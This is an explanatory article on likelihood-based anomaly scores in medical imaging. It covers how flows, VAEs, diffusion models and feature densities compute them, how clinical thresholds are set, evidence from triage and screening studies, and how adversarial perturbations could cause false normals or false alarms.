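# Likelihood scores in unsupervised medical anomaly detection and the risk of adversarial false diagnoses

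## What a likelihood score is and how it is computed for a scan

Unsupervised anomaly detection is a way to find abnormal medical scans using a statistical model trained only on scans of healthy people. The detector flags any new scan that departs from those it was trained on. Some detectors measure that departure by likelihood, the probability density that the trained model assigns to an image. A scan with a low likelihood then goes to a radiologist as possibly diseased.

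Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) argued in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* that an attack on a system of this kind can cause a false diagnosis, possibly a life-threatening one. However, their experiments attacked models of ordinary photographs rather than medical images, using CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), LSUN (bedrooms) and CelebA (celebrity faces).

An attacker adds a perturbation to the image, and a bound ε limits the size of this change. At ε = 8/255, no pixel value changes by more than 8 on the 0–255 grey scale. A likelihood-raising attack makes an abnormal image look probable, so the detector scores a diseased scan as normal (a false normal). A likelihood-lowering attack makes a normal image look improbable, so the detector scores a healthy scan as abnormal (a false alarm). How easily either attack works depends on how the detector computes its score, and there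 are at least six ways to compute it.

### Why the training scans are all healthy

Hospitals accumulate many normal scans through screening and routine examinations, but abnormal scans are scarce, especially those of rare diseases. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 149 studies, adds that experts have to outline or grade lesions by hand, which is expensive and partly subjective. It also notes that a new kind of disease may not fit any category in an existing classifier. *UMIAD-EGMF* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives rarity and missing labels as the reasons for building an unsupervised detector. A detector trained on healthy scans needs no examples of the disease it is meant to find, so in principle it can flag a condition that nobody thought to include.

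Unsupervised models are less accurate than supervised ones on diseases for which labelled scans exist. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies and found that no family of unsupervised models came near supervised models at outlining brain tumours on the standard benchmark.

The term "unsupervised" is also slightly inaccurate, because someone still has to label the training scans as healthy. *A versatile anomaly detection method for medical images* (Shibata, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector of this kind as semi-supervised because it needs those labels.

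### Scores, thresholds and error rates

For each image x, the detector computes an anomaly score s(x), which should rise with abnormality. It labels the image abnormal if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ, and normal otherwise. Some detectors score the whole image, while others score each pixel or voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent), which also shows where the abnormality is.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased scans that the detector flags, so every false normal lowers it. Specificity is the share of healthy scans that the detector does not flag, so every false alarm lowers it. Raising τ increases specificity but reduces sensitivity. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a random abnormal image gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. An AUROC of 50%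 is equivalent to guessing, and 0% means that every normal image scores higher than every abnormal one.

Interpreting an AUROC requires knowing whether the researchers ranked pixels or patients, which are different tasks because almost all the pixels in a diseased brain are healthy. One study that Mahé and colleagues collected tested an autoencoder on multiple sclerosis and reported a pixel-level AUROC of 88.6%. But the regions the autoencoder marked had a Dice overlap with the true lesions of only 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1, even with a threshold chosen afterwards to give the best result.

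### What a likelihood measures

A model represents a scan as a list of D numbers, one for each pixel or voxel. It spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible lists, and the likelihood p(x) is the probability density at scan x. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the density at the training scans as high as possible. In practice, developers do this by minimising the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log p(x), as the tutorial *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space* (Xie and Cheng, 2025) explains. A higher NLL means a less probable image, so the NLL can serve directly as the anomaly score.

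Researchers often convert the NLL to bits and divide it by D, the number of pixel values, to get bits per dimension. One model that Pope and colleagues trained averaged 3.4 bits per dimension on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. Each photograph has 3,072 values, so a typical NLL is about 10,400 bits, which means the model assigns that exact picture a probability of roughly one in 2 to the power of 10,400. Every image, healthy or not, is extremely improbable in this sense, so a score is informative only when compared with the scores of other images.

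The likelihood is also different from the probability that the patient is healthy. It is the density of this scan among healthy people, p(x | healthy). Bayes' theorem connects the two:

$$\log p(\text{healthy}\mid x)=\log p(x\mid\text{healthy})+\log p(\text{healthy})-\log p(x)$$

Here p(x) is the density of the scan among all patients, including sick ones. A model trained only on healthy scans does not estimate this density, so a harmless anatomical oddity and a tumour can get the same score.

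### A Gaussian for each voxel, worked by hand

The simplest density gives every voxel its own bell curve. After aligning the healthy scans, so that a given voxel falls on the same spot of anatomy in everyone, one computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each voxel. The NLL of a new scan is a sum over voxels:

$$\text{NLL}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left[\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}+\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma_i^2)\right]$$

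In a two-pixel scan of healthy people, suppose pixel 1 has a mean grey level of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and pixel 2 has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. The logarithm terms in the negative log-likelihood (NLL) add up to 5.75 for every image. A normal image with grey levels (105, 62) lies 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations from the means, so its NLL is 5.75 + (0.25 + 0.16)/2 = 5.95. An abnormal image with a bright spot in pixel 2 has grey levels (110, 80), which lie 1 and 4 standard deviations from the means, so its NLL is 5.75 + (1 + 16)/2 = 14.25.

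Suppose the hospital accepts false alarms in 5% of healthy scans. With two Gaussian pixels, the chance that a healthy image's score exceeds 5.75 + t is e to the power of −t. Setting this to 0.05 gives t = 3.00 and a threshold of τ = 8.75. The detector passes the normal image and flags the abnormal one. If the Gaussian is right, the specificity is 95%. The sensitivity cannot be calculated from this model, because the model does not describe disease.

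The trouble is that this model judges each voxel on its own. Suppose that in healthy people the two pixels brighten and darken together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image of (114, 53) breaks the pattern, since pixel 1 is bright while pixel 2 is dark. Yet each value is only 1.4 standard deviations out, and the NLL of 7.71 stays below the threshold. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix K, which records how every pixel varies with every other, catches the mismatch. Its log-likelihood is

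$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\log|K|-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^{T}K^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

and Pope and colleagues use this form for their theoretical analysis. With the threshold recomputed for the same 5% of false alarms, the three images score as follows.

| Grey levels | NLL with independent pixels (τ = 8.75) | NLL with correlation 0.9 (τ = 7.92) |
|---|---|---|
| (105, 62) | 5.95, normal | 5.05, normal |
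| (110, 80) | 14.25, abnormal | 30.71, abnormal |
| (114, 53) | 7.71, normal | 24.52, abnormal |

The full matrix K is impractical for a real scan. A 512 × 512-pixel chest X-ray has 262,144 values, so K would have about 69 billion entries. Variation in healthy anatomy is also not Gaussian.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that maps images to simple random noise and so gives an exact likelihood. The noise is usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. Write F for the map from noise to image and F⁻¹ for the way back. Xie and Cheng give the change-of-variables formula as

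$$\log p(x)=\log p_z\!\left(F^{-1}(x)\right)+\log\left|\det J_{F^{-1}}(x)\right|$$

The noise density, p_z, is easy to compute. The determinant of the Jacobian J, the matrix of all the map's partial derivatives, corrects for stretching. Where the map spreads a small region of images over a large region of noise, the image region has more probability per unit of volume, so the log-likelihood is higher.

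Determinants of large matrices take a lot of computation, so coupling layers are designed to make them easy to compute. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, a and b. It keeps a unchanged, feeds it into a small network that outputs a scale s(a) and a shift t(a), and replaces b with s(a)·b + t(a). This step is easy to undo because a is still available, so one can recompute the scale and shift, subtract the shift, and divide by the scale. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Each layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so a flow stacks many layers and shuffles or mixes the channels between them. RealNVP and Glow, the flows that Pope and colleagues attacked, both work this way.

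The two-pixel example needs only one coupling layer. Let a and b be the values of pixels 1 and 2, measured in standard deviations from their means. The layer keeps a and replaces b with (b − 0.9a)/0.436, which measures how far pixel 2 is from the value predicted from pixel 1. The mismatched image, (1.4, −1.4), becomes (1.4, −6.1). Standard Gaussian noise almost never produces such a point, and the formula gives the same NLL of 24.52 as the full covariance matrix. In a real flow, deep networks compute the scales and shifts, so the model can capture patterns that a covariance matrix cannot represent.

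"Exact" here means that the trained model's density is computed without approximation. That density may still differ from the distribution of real anatomy.

Shibata and colleagues were early to apply flows to medical scans. They trained Glow on 7,808 normal chest X-rays and a three-dimensional version of it on 250 normal head CT scans. Their main score was the Bayes expression above, and they estimated its p(x) with another flow trained on an unlabelled mixture of normal and abnormal scans. This score reached an AUROC of 78.3% on chest X-rays and 86.6% on head CT, though the CT test had only 33 normal and 33 abnormal scans. For pneumonia-like opacities, its AUROC was 86.8%, compared with 98.0% for a supervised classifier that they cite. The likelihood from the flow trained only on normal scans, used by itself, had an AUROC below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

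### Transformers over compressed codes

Another route turns the image into a sequence. A vector-quantised autoencoder compresses the scan into a grid of codes, each taken from a fixed codebook, much as a sentence consists of words from a dictionary. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, then goes through the codes in order and estimates the probability of each one given those before it. The likelihood of the whole sequence is the product:

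$$p(c_1,\dots,c_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(c_i\mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each code adds its own term to the NLL. A code with a conditional probability of 0.5 adds 0.7, while one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 and marks a part of the scan that looks like something rarely seen in healthy anatomy. Mahé and colleagues describe brain detectors that use such a transformer to move pathological codes toward healthy ones, so the likelihood guides a reconstruction. The density is defined over the codes rather than the pixels, so any detail lost in compression has no effect on it.

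### Variational autoencoders and diffusion models

A variational autoencoder (VAE) supplies only a lower bound. Its encoder maps an image x to a distribution q(z|x) over a short latent code z, and its decoder maps codes back to images. The true likelihood would require an integral over every possible code. Developers compute this instead:

$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\!\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

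The expectation is higher when the decoder reconstructs the image more faithfully. If the decoder is Gaussian with a fixed variance, the expectation is the negative squared reconstruction error, up to a scaling factor and an added constant. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence lowers the bound when the image's codes stray from p(z), the standard Gaussian they are supposed to follow. The negative of the bound can serve as an anomaly score, but it may be high either because the image is improbable or because the encoder fits the image badly and leaves the bound loose.

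According to Mahé and colleagues, some VAE detectors compute the score from the reconstruction error alone, while others also include the KL term. Liu and colleagues cite an early comparison in which combining gradients of the KL term with the reconstruction error made brain tumour localisation more stable.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training, an algorithm adds Gaussian noise to healthy scans in many small steps and a network learns to reverse them. The random noising has a deterministic twin, an ordinary differential equation dx/dt = v(x, t) under which the distribution of images is the same at every moment. Xie and Cheng explain how this "probability flow" equation yields a likelihood. One follows the scan x(0) along its path to the noise x(T) and adds up the expansion on the way:

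$$\log p_0(x(0))=\log p_T(x(T))+\int_0^T\nabla\cdot v(x(t),t)\,dt$$

The divergence ∇·v measures how fast neighbouring paths spread apart, and it serves the same purpose as the Jacobian determinant in an ordinary flow. For large images, programs usually estimate it by random sampling, so the score has numerical error and takes a lot of computation. The diffusion detectors that Mahé and colleagues describe mostly use a shorter procedure, which adds some noise to the scan, removes it with the model, and compares the result with the original.

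### Densities over the features of a pretrained network

A density can also be fitted to features instead of pixels. A network pretrained on photographs, typically the ImageNet collection, turns each patch of a scan into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes texture and shape. The density is then fitted to the feature vectors of healthy scans. PaDiM, which Liu and colleagues treat as representative, fits a Gaussian at each position and scores by the Mahalanobis distance. The square of that distance is the term (x − μ)ᵀK⁻¹(x − μ) in the Gaussian formula, with features in place of pixels, so at any one position the distance and the NLL rank images identically. PatchCore instead stores a selection of healthy feature vectors and measures the distance to the nearest one, without fitting a density.

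SimpleSliceNet, the detector in *Efficient slice anomaly detection network for 3D brain MRI Volume* (Zhang and Mohsenzadeh, 2025), applies a flow to such features, taken from an ImageNet network tuned on separate MRI slices. The flow has eight coupling layers and also receives each feature's position in the image. Zhang and Mohsenzadeh trained the detector on scans of 576 healthy people and tested it on 1,000 patients with brain tumours. A pixel's score is 1 − exp(log p), which rises as the likelihood falls, and a slice's score is that of its highest-scoring pixel.

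The flow's pixel-level AUROC was 95.55%, about the same as PatchCore's 95.51% and well above the 88.77% of EDC, a reconstruction method. EDC had the highest slice-level AUROC, at 79.82% compared with 75.31% for the flow. Likelihood alone does not account for the flow's results, because Zhang and Mohsenzadeh also trained it to separate healthy features from noisy copies of them. Without that step, its AUROC fell to 92.43% for pixels and 69.27% for slices. The test also included no healthy people. Its normal slices came from the tumour patients, so the results don't show how many false alarms the detector would raise in screening.

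Li and colleagues tried a similar combination on breast ultrasound, brain MRI and head CT. Its gains in localisation over the next best method were mostly tiny, at 0.01 percentage points on ultrasound, 0.33 on MRI and 2.37 on CT. Flow likelihoods on features therefore look competitive with other scores, but not clearly better.

### How common likelihood scores are

Most medical detectors don't compute a likelihood. They use reconstruction error, which is the difference between the scan and the model's redrawing of it as a healthy one. A plain autoencoder, which compresses an image into a small code and rebuilds it, defines no probability density, so it cannot give a likelihood. Reconstruction error can also fail to track likelihood. A powerful autoencoder may copy a tumour accurately and give a low error to an image that is very improbable among healthy scans, while a weak one blurs fine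 healthy detail and produces an error where nothing is wrong.

Of the 33 brain imaging studies that Mahé and colleagues reviewed, 9 used autoencoders, 9 used VAEs and 11 used diffusion models. The other 4 used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Most of the studies rely on reconstruction. Normalizing flows appear only as parts added to some of the VAEs.

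Likelihood scoring is plainly a minority method across medicine, not just in brain imaging. Liu and colleagues write that current scores usually come from reconstruction errors, deviations in features or differences in similarity, and they treat flows as one of five branches of feature-based detection. Li and colleagues observed in March 2026 that flow-based detectors are still used mainly to find industrial defects. Neither review counts detectors by type of score, so the exact share that use likelihood is unknown. An attack on likelihoods directly concerns the detectors that use them. Detectors that score by reconstruction error or by distance to stored features need separate tests, because an attacker would have to change a different number.

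## Setting the threshold and deciding what the score may do in the clinic

An anomaly score affects a patient only after a hospital has set a threshold and decided what happens to the scans on either side of it. The hospital can use the score to reorder the list of scans waiting for a radiologist, to label some scans normal, or to keep unusual scans away from another program, such as one that plans radiotherapy. Depending on the use, a wrong score may delay a reading by a few minutes or lead to a missed diagnosis. This is true of any anomaly score, so studies of detectors that don't use likelihoods are also informative.

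### Choosing the threshold

The simplest way to set the threshold requires only healthy scans. The developer scores healthy scans that the model did not see in training and sets the threshold at the value that, say, 5% of them exceed. As in the two-pixel example, this determines the specificity (here about 95%) but not the sensitivity.

In practice, many developers also use diseased scans to set the threshold. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025), a benchmark of six models trained on scans of healthy people, uses the threshold that gives the best average Dice overlap on validation scans. It describes tuning on abnormal scans as standard practice, although this departs from unsupervised learning. A threshold tuned this way may suit the lesions in the validation set better than a disease absent from it.

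*MIRTO* (2026), an evaluation protocol for brain MRI, instead starts by limiting the volume of tissue that a detector may wrongly mark, for example to an average of 10 cm³ per scan. It then picks the threshold within that limit that has the best Dice overlap, provided that its sensitivity is within 3 percentage points of the best available.

Thresholds for whole-scan scores are often set to maximise Youden's index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) uses this method. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity. Among the emergency patients tested in that paper, non-emergencies outnumbered emergencies by eight to one, so the index in effect counted one missed emergency as no worse than eight false alarms, a weighting few doctors would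 deliberately choose.

*Faster and Better* (Finck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter rule. It allowed no diseased scan in the calibration set to be labelled "normal", and kept false alarms as low as possible within that limit. The calibration set had only 61 scans, healthy and diseased together. Even if all 61 had been diseased, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 5%, at 95% confidence.

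### One threshold applied to 1,795 emergency patients

Lee and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on the head CT scans of 34,085 healthy people. For each new scan, the network produces the closest healthy-looking version. The program then measures the difference R between the two versions of each slice, counting only the region it has marked as a likely lesion. It standardises this difference by the mean μ and standard deviation σ for healthy scans at the same level of the head, and adds up the 32 slices:

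$$\text{anomaly score}=\sum_{i=1}^{32}\frac{R(x_i)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The results show what happens to patients when an anomaly score is wrong. The score here is a reconstruction error, so we can't infer from them how accurate a likelihood would be.

The main test covered 1,795 consecutive patients who had a head CT in the emergency department of a second hospital. Of these, 197 had an emergency, most often bleeding in the skull. The AUROC was 87%. At the threshold with the best Youden index, the detector found 153 emergencies and missed 44. It raised 305 false alarms and correctly passed the other 1,293 scans. (A false alarm here is any non-emergency that the detector flagged, including scans with an old or harmless abnormality.)

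A radiologist looking at a flagged scan wants to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged scans that are emergencies. It is 153/(153 + 305), or 33%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged scans that are not emergencies, is 1,293/(1,293 + 44), or 96.7%, so about one unflagged scan in 30 was an emergency. The negative predictive value is high partly because 89% of the patients had no emergency.

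Lee and colleagues also tried two lower thresholds, chosen to reach 95% and 100% sensitivity on a separate set of tuning scans. The counts for these thresholds in the table below are calculated from rounded percentages, so they may be off by a few scans.

| Target on the tuning scans | Found | Missed | False alarms | Correctly passed | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
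| Best Youden index | 153 | 44 | 305 | 1,293 | 33% | 96.7% |
| 95% sensitivity | 175 | 22 | 591 | 1,007 | 23% | 97.9% |
| 100% sensitivity | 189 | 8 | 847 | 751 | 18% | 98.9% |

Moving from the top row to the bottom finds 36 more emergencies but adds 542 false alarms, about 15 for each additional emergency. More than half of all scans would then be flagged.

Predictive values also depend on how common disease is. If π is the share of patients who are ill, the positive predictive value is

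$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

With the sensitivity and specificity from the top row, 80% of flagged patients would be ill in a test set where half the patients are ill, compared with 33% in this emergency department and 4% in a screening programme where one person in 100 is ill. A study with equal numbers of healthy and diseased scans therefore makes flags look much more reliable than they would be in screening.

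The table also shows that a threshold doesn't keep its sensitivity at a new hospital. The one meant to catch every emergency caught 96%, and the one meant to catch 95% caught 89%. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, saw a larger shift with a supervised mammography program. They set its threshold on data from 2016 and ran it in 2023 at two British screening services, without letting it affect care. It flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, and they had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. The AUROC for single breasts was 98%, the same as in the older data. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank cases, so it can stay high while the threshold is badly wrong.

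### Reordering the worklist

Lee and colleagues tested using their detector to decide which scan a radiologist should open next. Two radiologists read all 1,795 scans twice, once with the detector and once without, at least two weeks apart. The scans came in blocks of 23. With the detector on, flagged scans were marked in red and moved to the front of their block in order of score.

The detector cut the median wait for emergencies, measured from the start of the block, from 422.5 seconds to 70.5 seconds. The median time saved across all 197 emergencies, including those the detector missed, was 294 seconds, or about five minutes. The 44 missed emergencies waited a median of 71 seconds longer than they would have without the detector. A block had about six flagged scans on average, so about three would move ahead of an unflagged scan in the middle of the block, each taking roughly half a minute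 to read. The threshold meant for 100% sensitivity would flag about 13 of the 23 scans, so the eight emergencies it still missed would probably wait longer than these 44 did.

An attacker who pushes an emergency below the threshold does more damage than the 71 seconds suggest, because the patient also loses the place at the front of the queue that the detector would have given. The loss is about six minutes, the difference between 70.5 seconds for emergencies overall and the median of 449.8 seconds for missed ones. Lowering a flagged scan's score may delay the patient even if the score stays above the threshold, since the scan moves behind other flagged scans. Pushing one healthy scan above the threshold does little harm, because each patient it overtakes waits half a minute longer. Pushing many healthy scans above it would fill the front of the queue and leave the real emergencies about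 where they would have been without a detector.

A six-minute delay could matter for a patient with a brain bleed, but a radiologist still reads the scan. The delay grows with the length of the queue, and many hospital queues are far longer than 23 scans. It also depends on how the software uses the score. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites Momin and colleagues' systematic review of 38 studies, in which programs that reordered the worklist cut turnaround times by 43.7%, while those that only displayed a notice cut them by 7.6%. An attack on the score would presumably affect waiting times less if the score only triggers a notice.

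The study by Lee and colleagues was a simulation using old scans. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a prospective trial of a detector trained only on normal scans, or a report of such a detector in routine diagnostic use. The Radiological Society of North America's 2025 piece on an anomaly detector for breast MRI, *AI tool accurately detects tumors on breast MRI*, said that prospective studies were still needed before clinical use. Limited accuracy may be part of the reason. *MammoDiff*, a study of a mammography detector trained with only coarse labels, concludes that at any practical threshold the detector would miss more cancers or recall more women than an ordinary supervised classifier.

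Supervised programs have been tested in large trials in the same roles. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, switched prioritisation on or off at random from day to day for 93,326 chest X-rays in five British hospital trusts. With prioritisation, the median time to a report was 34 hours instead of 47. But patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan either way, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not change significantly. In a similar pathway, an attack that only changed an X-ray's place in the queue would probably not delay the diagnosis, because most of the wait comes after the X-ray is reported.

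### Labelling a scan as normal

The detector that Finck and colleagues tested uses a Gaussian for each voxel, as in the two-pixel example, fitted to 191 normal head CT scans. It counts the voxels in a new scan that fall outside the normal range and converts their share of the brain into a score between 0 and 1. *Automated Detection of Ischemic Stroke and Subsequent Patient Triage* (Finck, Schinz and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the same tool on stroke patients and gives the normal range as the middle 90% of healthy values. A healthy brain will therefore have many voxels outside the range, and the patient's label depends on how many. The score doesn't depend on how far outside the range each voxel lies, so it isn't the full likelihood, although it comes from the same fitted densities.

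Each scanner has its own lower and upper thresholds. A scan that scores below the lower threshold is labelled "normal", one that scores above the upper threshold "pathological", and anything in between "inconclusive".

The 2022 study used 80 scans from one scanner, 40 normal and 40 with tumours, strokes, bleeding or other findings. The tool labelled all 40 diseased scans pathological, 20 of the normal scans normal, and the other 20 inconclusive. Four neuroradiologists read every scan with and without these labels, four weeks apart. With the labels, they got 3 of 320 readings wrong instead of 11, and missed 17 of 356 individual findings instead of 30. Average reading time fell from 65.1 to 54.9 seconds. Most of the saving came from normal scans, and the inconclusive label saved no time.

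These are good results from a small and artificial sample. Half of the scans were diseased, whereas Finck and colleagues note that up to 80% of routine head CT scans look normal. The tool missed none of the 40 diseased scans, but that is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 7%. Four of the eleven authors worked for deepc, the company that owns the tool. The most important limitation for judging an attack is that the tool made no mistakes, so the readers never saw a diseased scan with a green "normal" label, and the study didn't test whether they would have caught one.

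German breast screening provides better evidence on how readers treat a normal label. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 260,739 women. At least one radiologist used a supervised program to read each woman's mammograms. The program labelled 59% of the examinations normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these and 30 seconds on examinations with no label. They still found 20 cancers among the examinations labelled normal.

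The program also raised an alert when a radiologist had judged an examination normal but the program had scored it as highly suspicious. Alerts that radiologists accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. An attacker who lowered a cancer's score far enough would suppress this alert and cause the program to label the examination normal, which could encourage the radiologist to read it more quickly. The radiologist could still find the cancer, but with less help from the program.

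Some trials have gone further and let the label replace the reader. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes a Spanish trial of 31,301 women in which a mammogram counted as normal without a human reading if a supervised program rated it low-risk. Compared with standard double reading, which ran in parallel, the automated strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but it also recalled 14.8% more women. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran another commercial program silently on 63,083 chest X-rays at five British hospital sites. It labelled 12,422 of them normal, and expert review found 31 clinically significant misses, or about one for every 400 normal labels.

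Removing the human reader from low-risk scans may well be worthwhile at error rates like these, but the rates are averages over scans that nobody is known to have altered. An attacker can choose to alter a scan with a large, obvious tumour that the program would never miss by accident. If no person opens scans labelled normal, even a tumour this obvious could go undetected until the patient has symptoms or another scan.

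Pushing a healthy scan over the threshold usually does less harm in this role because a flag sends the scan to a person, but how much less depends on who reads it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without computer marks. On scans where the marks were false, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 23% of readings, down from 63% without the marks. The ratings of very experienced readers did not change. False flags can also slow radiologists down. In one study in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* for brain haemorrhage, they took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer over falsely flagged scans, although the difference was only 2.5 seconds in the study by Lee and colleagues.

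### Filtering scans before another program uses them

An anomaly score can also guard other software. Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies*, built a detector to check MRI scans before radiotherapy programs process them. As an example of what can go wrong, they show a patient with a metal hip implant. A program that converts MRI into a synthetic CT image, which the clinic uses for planning treatment, left out bone and invented soft tissue around the implant. (The manufacturer excludes patients with hip implants from the program's intended use, but the program produced an image anyway.)

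This detector uses a likelihood from a transformer over compressed codes. It marks areas where the negative log-likelihood exceeds a threshold, adds areas where the scan differs from a "healed" version of itself, and counts the marked pixels. It reached an AUROC of 95% on a small set of real pelvic anomalies and 81% on brain MRI, but missed all five patients with a hydrogel spacer, a gel that doctors place between the prostate and the rectum. Kadhim and colleagues write that each site, scanner and task needs its own threshold. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* applies the same idea to abdominal CT scans on which a liver-outlining program fails.

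In a fully automated chain, a false normal from the filter passes straight to the next program, and an error there can carry over into the treatment plan. A false alarm stops the chain until someone reviews or repeats the scan, so an attacker could use false alarms to delay treatment. The amount of protection the filter gives is unknown. Kadhim and colleagues did not test whether high scores predict errors in the later programs, or whether scans that pass the filter yield reliable plans.

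### What an inconclusive band prevents

An inconclusive label is useful only if somebody acts on it. In the stroke study, the tool by Finck and colleagues labelled 34 of 111 scans inconclusive, and 15 of those showed disease. Nine of the 15 had a hyperdense vessel sign, a bright artery that suggests a clot. In 8 of the 15, the tool's map of abnormal voxels also missed the main lesion. Finck and colleagues argue that doctors should treat an inconclusive scan as positive until shown otherwise. Under that rule, the tool missed none of the 79 diseased patients but classed only 13 of the 32 healthy ones as negative. The best single threshold, which they chose afterwards from the same data, would have classed all 32 healthy patients as negative and missed about six diseased ones.

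If inconclusive scans get the same treatment as pathological ones, the band has the same effect as a lower threshold. Suppose the hospital in the two-pixel example keeps the original threshold of 8.75 and adds a lower one of 6.44, which half of healthy images exceed. The mismatched image (114, 53) has an NLL of 7.71, so an attacker can no longer pass it off as normal, even though the model still treats the pixels as independent.

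With the single threshold, an attacker can get the abnormal image (110, 80) labelled normal by darkening pixel 2 by 9 grey levels, from 80 to 71. With the band, that change only makes the result "inconclusive", and the attacker has to darken the pixel by 17 grey levels, to 63, to get a normal label. However, the band makes it easier to take the normal label away from the healthy image (105, 62). Brightening pixel 2 by 4 grey levels is enough, whereas the single threshold required 10 to raise a false alarm.

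A band therefore makes it harder for an attacker to produce a false normal, but easier to trigger an unnecessary review. That is a sensible trade if a radiologist reads every inconclusive scan promptly. The band doesn't stop an attacker who can move the score by more than its width. It also gives little protection to diseased scans that start inside it, such as the 15 in the stroke study, because they already lack the pathological label and some may need only a slight change in score to become "normal".

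## Checking what the score misses when nobody is attacking

A threshold works only if abnormal scans tend to score higher than healthy ones. Likelihood-based scores may not meet this condition, even without an attacker. An image quite unlike the training data may score unusually low, and a real lesion may barely change the score of the whole scan.

### Foreign images with better scores than familiar ones

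Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and then scored images from SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 dimensions, the average NLL of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits lower, even though the training data included no such images. A detector that flags high NLL would flag ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs before the house numbers.

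This result became known as the likelihood paradox. It also appeared in VAEs and in PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models did not remove it, and stopping training earlier would not either. The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers. In the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

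Newer models have the same problem. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a continuous flow, which computes likelihoods by following a differential equation, as diffusion models can. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 10.5% with CIFAR-10 as the normal set and house numbers as the abnormal one, and 98.0% with the two sets swapped.

### Why the most probable image is one that nobody has

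One explanation is that high density and high probability are different things when an image has many pixels. A standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, about the number of pixels in a 100 × 100 image, shows the difference. Its NLL is

$$\text{NLL}(x)=\tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi+\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$$

At the mean image, x = 0, the NLL is 9,189 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). In a random sample, each squared coordinate averages 1, so ‖x‖² is close to 10,000 and the NLL is close to 14,189. The mean image therefore has an NLL about 5,000 nats lower than a typical sample, and no image has a higher density.

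Yet samples almost never fall near the mean. Their distance from it is almost always between 98 and 102, and the chance of a distance below 90 is less than one in 10⁴⁴. The density is highest at the mean, but the region around it has so little volume that it contains almost no probability. Nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell of radius √D, which is the typical set of this Gaussian.

Similarly, the average of many aligned brain scans is a smooth blur without any individual's folds. No patient has such a brain, but a Gaussian fitted to those scans gives it the lowest possible NLL, so a detector that flags only high NLLs would not flag it.

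Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that the paradox works the same way. They point out that samples from a model trained on CIFAR-10 never look like house numbers, even though the model gives house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images.

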